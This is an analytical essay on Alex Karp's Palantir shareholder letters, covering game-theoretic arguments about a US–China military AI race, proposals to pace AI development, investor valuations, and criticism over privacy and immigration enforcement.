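| America restrains itself | 3 | 1 |
| America builds | 4 | 2 |

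In the prisoner's dilemma, America should build AI for defence whether or not it expects China to do so. Building gives America a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China builds. The same reasoning applies to China, so both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

| Stag hunt (author's illustration) | China restrains itself | China builds |
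|---|---|---|
| America restrains itself | 4 | 1 |
| America builds | 3 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating, America's best choice depends on how much it trusts China to restrain itself. If *p* is the chance that China does, America's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from building. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than one half.

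The games differ only in whether a country would rather have military AI to itself than see nobody have it. Karp has said things that point each way. "Either we win or China will win," he told CNBC in 2025, according to NBC News' *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* (2025), which leaves even less room for a bargain than the prisoner's dilemma does. Yet in March 2026 he reportedly said that without adversaries he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely". The remark comes from gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), an AI-generated article that relays a social media post, so it needs some caution. If he said it, he thinks AI is dangerous enough to give up even when nobody threatens America, which is close to the ranking in the stag hunt. (It is not quite the same, because a rival that holds back this year can start again next year.)

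Both games also show why verification matters. In the stag hunt, inspections can raise *p* above one half by giving each side grounds for trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that trusts its rival still gains by cheating, so inspections have to remove that gain. Suppose a country that cheats gets 4 until its rival finds out and starts building too, and 2 from then on. If the rival finds out less than halfway through the agreement, the cheat averages less than the 3 it would have got by complying. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing a new data centre large enough to train a leading model. They would be much less likely to notice an army loading an existing model into its targeting software, which is the kind of military AI Palantir sells.

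Karp has a good argument against the West pausing alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that both sides can check. The distinction became pressing in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

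Karp's objection applies more to Amodei's plan than to the employees' request, because an American law would not slow Chinese labs. Waiting two or three months with each generation could use up much of the American lead, which is only months long. America does have some room to wait. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

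As far as is known, Karp has not replied directly to either proposal. His August letter appeared six days after the employees' letter and is about the labs' hold on their customers, not the pace of research. The closest he has come to an answer was in November 2025, when he said that America must "absorb a lot of risk" in the AI race, according to Axios' *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025). Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

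### Is the industry still reluctant?

Karp complained that engineers would build software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines. He had good examples when he wrote the essay. Google had declined to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested, and in 2019 Microsoft employees had objected to a contract with the US Army, writing that they "did not sign up to develop weapons".

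By 2026 the premise needed revising. Karp's May 2025 letter had already said that some in Silicon Valley had "turned a corner and begun following our lead". Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of Defense has contracts with four leading AI developers: Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. All four contracts limit what the military may do with the technology, and the department has been negotiating to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes". The remaining dispute is about who sets the limits. A company that sells to the military but refuses certain uses has already done most of what Karp asked for in 2023, and his premises don't show that it must also allow those uses.

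One of the earliest replies to the essay, *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (Meyer, 2023), appeared in a Fortune newsletter the next day. Meyer warned readers to beware of self-interest among those who call for closer ties between the military and the technology industry. He made the same point about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose venture capital firm had invested in military AI. The best defence of Karp is that a salesman can be right about the danger, and that Karp admitted in the essay that Palantir "has a stake in this debate". But he also described the company's interests and the country's as "fundamentally aligned", which a sceptic would want him to prove. His stake is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell the product.

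Meyer wrote that China's progress in military AI might justify what Karp wanted, but that "the knockout evidence isn't public". Karp's defenders can answer that armies hide their best work and that a country that waits for proof may start too late. They have since gained some evidence about China's ability in AI, though not about its armed forces. On the February 2025 earnings call, Palantir's Shyam Sankar called the engineering of R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, "exquisite" and told listeners not to assume that the Chinese merely copy.

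Karp ends the essay with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. Einstein had no proof that Germany was building one, but acting without proof was reasonable. Germany never came close to a bomb and had largely dropped out of the race by 1942. The United States finished its bomb after Germany surrendered and used it on Japan. The case supports preparing under uncertainty while continuing to check whether the rival is still in the race.

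Meyer also objected that companies tied closely to the American military could lose business with allies if relations soured. Europeans had already come to doubt the United States because of the first Trump presidency and Edward Snowden's disclosures of American spying. Avoiding Pentagon work would not solve the whole problem, since Meyer notes that American intelligence agencies can compel American companies to hand over foreigners' data whether or not those companies make weapons. Still, several European governments have since moved away from Palantir, much as he feared. Karp told CNBC in 2025 that America's European allies "are going to have to learn from us", which doesn't address whether they trust the United States enough to depend on its software.

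## How have investors and critics received the letters?

Karp's most devoted readers own Palantir shares. His critics have mostly responded to other things, such as the company's contracts, his remarks on earnings calls and an April 2026 post that summarized his book. Few have challenged a shareholder letter directly. One exception is the New York City Comptroller, who oversees pension funds that own the stock.

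### Small investors and doubtful analysts

Retail investors have followed the letters from the start. Amit Kukreja, who has owned Palantir shares since 2021 and runs a popular YouTube channel on investing, reads each letter aloud on a livestream. He told Mathews that people complain about Karp's abstractions, but that on a closer look they are "the most real thing you could say". In October 2025 he estimated that Karp's following had grown "100x" in a year. The share price had risen sharply over the same period, so the returns probably attracted many of the new readers before they took an interest in Karp's philosophy.

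Palantir courts retail investors. Epistrophy, an investment newsletter, found the company selling a numbered, limited-edition Alex Karp T-shirt for $75. Briefly's *Palantir CEO celebrates one cash culture to rule them all* quotes Karp's boast in the November 2025 letter that Palantir had given retail investors returns "previously limited to the most successful venture capitalists in Palo Alto". South reports that on the November 2026 call, Karp thanked them for having "defended us" against attacks he called "ridiculously stupid and malicious".

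Professional analysts have been less enthusiastic, but their doubts are about the share price, not the letters' contents. *Palantir's controversy is the product*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives figures that show why. The last row of the table is the first row divided by the second.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $15 billion | $453 billion | about 30-fold |
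| Annual sales | $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion | about 2.4-fold |
| Market value per dollar of sales | about $8 | about $100 | about 13-fold |

Palantir's sales more than doubled, but most of the rise in its share price came from investors paying far more for each dollar of sales. They were betting that growth would speed up, and it did. Joseph Bonner of Argus Research stopped recommending the shares in late 2024 because the price was "getting ahead of what the company fundamentals can support", according to Gizmodo. The shares then rose 154 per cent in the first ten months of 2025.

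Even so, the doubts have continued. In February 2026 the shares cost 140.5 times the profit that analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to The Star's *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales* (2026). The article quotes Zavier Wong of the trading platform eToro as saying that "valuation question marks won't disappear". By November, South put the multiple at 86. If the share price then stayed the same, profit would have to reach about 3.4 times the forecast for the multiple to fall to 25. That would take less than two years if profit doubled every year, but nearly five if it grew by 30 per cent a year. The value of the shares therefore depends heavily on expected growth.

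This sensitivity helps explain why the shares have fallen after excellent results. They lost 7.95 per cent on 4 November 2025, the day after the third-quarter results. Paoli (2025), in *Palantir CEO celebrates ‘anti-woke’ playbook and ‘cultus’ winning strategy*, reports that the shares had first jumped 7 per cent and that analysts did not think the results justified the valuation.

A year later, after even faster growth, the shares rose about 1.5 per cent in after-hours trading before dropping 3.6 per cent, according to Gerut. MarketWatch's *Here's why Palantir's stock is down despite a 'bombastic' quarter* (2026) quotes Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion, who thought the stock had been "priced to perfection". Louie DiPalma of the investment bank William Blair pointed to the value of new contracts with American companies, which had grown by 11 per cent in a year, compared with 153 per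 cent in the previous quarter.

By the next afternoon Palantir's shares were down 2.94 per cent on the day and 12.94 per cent on the week, so roughly 10 points of the weekly fall came before the company published its results and the letter. Technology shares were falling generally that week, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost $505 billion in market value after its own results.

These share price movements don't show whether investors approve of Karp's politics. In November 2025 the price rose and then fell after the same letter. The letter also comes out alongside the results and the forecast, so its effect is hard to isolate. Investors also trade on expected returns, so a pacifist may buy because she expects the Pentagon to spend more, and an admirer of Karp may sell because he thinks $173 is too high. A political letter published without results on an ordinary trading day would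 be a better test, though even then investors might only be guessing how government buyers would react.

### A sales pitch presented as principle

Transformer makes the fullest case that Karp's politics serve the business. Its article responds to the April 2026 post and to Palantir's rhetoric in general, but the argument applies equally to the letters, which share the same themes. Transformer describes Palantir's real work, cleaning up scattered data and making them usable, as fairly dull, though a former British official quoted in the article considers it difficult and valuable. Transformer argues that talk of war and civilization supports the share price by making the product seem more exciting, and reassures American security agencies that Palantir will not abandon a contract when the work becomes unpopular. The rhetoric may lose Palantir business in Europe, but Transformer thinks American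 contracts make up for that.

The theory is plausible, but Transformer shows only that the rhetoric could help the business, and it hedges the point about the share price with "arguably" and "might well be". Karp's record also fits sincere belief, at least on culture. Paoli describes him as a major donor to Joe Biden and to Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign who said in July 2024 that he would vote against Donald Trump. But on an earnings call two months earlier, Karp had already called "wokeness" a form of "thin pagan religion", so he held that view before it matched the politics of the government he sells to.

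A commercial interest does not make Karp's arguments unsound, but it does weaken his word. In terms of probability, a reader who learns that Karp has made a claim should revise the odds that it is true as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance he makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance he makes it if it is false)

If Karp would be equally likely to say that AI decides wars whether or not it does, his saying so is no evidence either way, and readers have to look at his reasons. His motive hardly matters when he argues that adversaries will not pause, because anyone can examine his reasons. It matters much more when he describes things that outsiders cannot see, such as how well Palantir's software restrains the agencies that use it.

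Karp's reply, which he gave Mathews as his reason for writing as he does, is that stating his assumptions lets readers debate them. He added that employees regularly criticize his views on the company's internal chat and that nobody at Palantir has to share his opinions on Ukraine, Israel or immigration enforcement. His answer is partly fair, since a stated assumption is easier to attack than a hidden one. But Karp handles the debate he invites poorly. In the November 2025 letter he wrote that his detractors were in "a kind of deranged and self-destructive befuddlement", and a year later he expressed his wish to see those who mocked the company suffer.

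### The cultural claims

The November 2025 letter, in which Karp rejected the equality of all cultures, drew mostly ridicule, though neither Fortune nor Gizmodo tried to show that he was wrong. Fortune (2025) called the letter "biting". Gizmodo called it a manifesto and compared Karp to a smirking man in a viral video. Gizmodo's most substantial objection concerned Karp's reference to Palantir's value "in the vulgar, financial sense". The writer thought it odd for a shareholder letter to tell investors that the company's real significance was its influence over world politics and that money was an afterthought. This is nearly the opposite of Transformer's complaint.

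On 18 April 2026 Palantir posted 22 points from *The Technological Republic* on X. The post called for the United States to consider bringing back the military draft, repeated Karp's claim that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt", and called the disarmament of Germany and Japan after the Second World War an overcorrection. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the post had 32 million views within four days, and that its claim that some cultures are "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful" drew the most scrutiny. That claim stood out because Palantir supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

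Several British politicians were appalled by the post. In *The philosopher king of Palantir*, Smith quotes one member of Parliament who called it "the ramblings of a supervillain" and another who thought it might be a parody of a RoboCop film. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, accused Palantir of "naked ideological motivations" and said it should be "nowhere near our public services".

Karp had published these ideas in the book a year before the post, and had attacked "hollow" pluralism in a shareholder letter five months before it. The size of the audience explains part of the difference in reception. Britain was also debating whether Palantir should handle health service data, so the company's opinions had become a public matter. Smith adds that the British had grown nervous of America and took the post as a claim to dominate them too. He finds the book's preface much more measured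 than the post, which suggests that reducing the argument to 22 assertions made it less tolerable.

Collins's conclusion needs another step, because a hospital can buy reliable software from a company whose politics its doctors detest. Those politics become relevant if they affect what the company will do with its access or what it will help a government do. The civil-liberties critics have concentrated on the second possibility.

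### Privacy and immigration enforcement

On 17 June 2025 Senator Ron Wyden, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and eight other members of Congress sent Karp a letter, which the Senate Finance Committee (2025) published. Citing press reports, they accused Palantir of helping the Internal Revenue Service build a searchable "mega-database" of taxpayers' records that other agencies could probably use. They also objected to its work on finding people for ICE to deport. American law generally bars officials from inspecting tax returns for purposes it does not authorize, and the Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to reach a formal agreement before matching their records with another agency's. The members quoted Karp from an earnings call and his Oppenheimer essay, but they focused on the contracts and did not discuss the shareholder letters.

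Thirteen former Palantir employees published an open letter in 2025 that, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, criticized the company's work with the Trump administration.

Criticism grew in January 2026, when two American citizens were shot dead during ICE's operations in Minneapolis. Karp responded to concerns about privacy in his shareholder letter of 2 February, though The Star notes that he defended the technology without mentioning the operations in Minnesota. He wrote that the best protection against intrusion into private life is a technical platform with "granular permissioning capabilities", so that the state "can see only what ought to be seen", and "functional audit logs" to catch abuse from inside and outside.

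Permissions of this kind apply to individual records or even to parts of them. A tax inspector might be able to open a person's tax return but not their medical history, while an immigration officer could open neither. An audit log records who opened what and when, so an officer who looks up a former girlfriend leaves a trace. Karp has a good point, because an official can misuse a badly built database without anyone finding out.

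However, these controls enforce whatever rules the people in charge have set. If a government decides that immigration officers may read tax records, the software will give them access and log each use. Karp's letter deals with officials who break the rules, whereas Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez were worried about what leaders might order officials to do. Karp also compares a combined system that has controls with one that lacks them, while his critics compare the combined system with leaving the records in separate agencies, where an official who wants someone's tax return has to ask for it and give a reason.

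Two days after Karp's letter, Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, quoted it to a member of Palantir's board. Levine oversees five public pension systems with about $311 billion in assets. In his *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), he asked the independent directors to commission an outside study of Palantir's work for ICE and its parent department, and to publish the findings that were not commercially confidential. He argued that because Palantir had justified its government work by its values, the board had a greater duty to check that the work lived up to them.

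Levine also recalled that in 2020 Palantir had "purposefully" declined to work with the branch of ICE that carries out deportations, because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". Press reports suggest that it has since taken on such work. If permissions and logs were enough protection, it is hard to see why the company refused in 2020. Palantir could answer that its controls have improved, and the study Levine wants could examine whether they have. But he can only ask for it, because the founders and executives hold disproportionate voting power.

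A proper test of Karp's claim would start by establishing which ICE staff can open which other agencies' records, who can widen that access, and how often someone has. Independent auditors could then use ordinary staff accounts to try to open records without a valid reason, and count how many attempts the system blocked and how many of the successful ones drew any follow-up. A count of officials caught misusing their access would be harder to interpret, because a high number could mean good detection or widespread abuse.

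There is some evidence that the software can expose misconduct by insiders. Transformer reports that London's Metropolitan Police has opened investigations or disciplinary action against hundreds of its own staff based on a Palantir tool's findings. But in that case the force's leaders were checking on their subordinates. Wyden, Ocasio-Cortez and their colleagues asked Karp seven questions, including what the Trump administration has requested that Palantir refused to provide. An answer to that question would be the most useful evidence of whether anything restrains the leaders who use the software.
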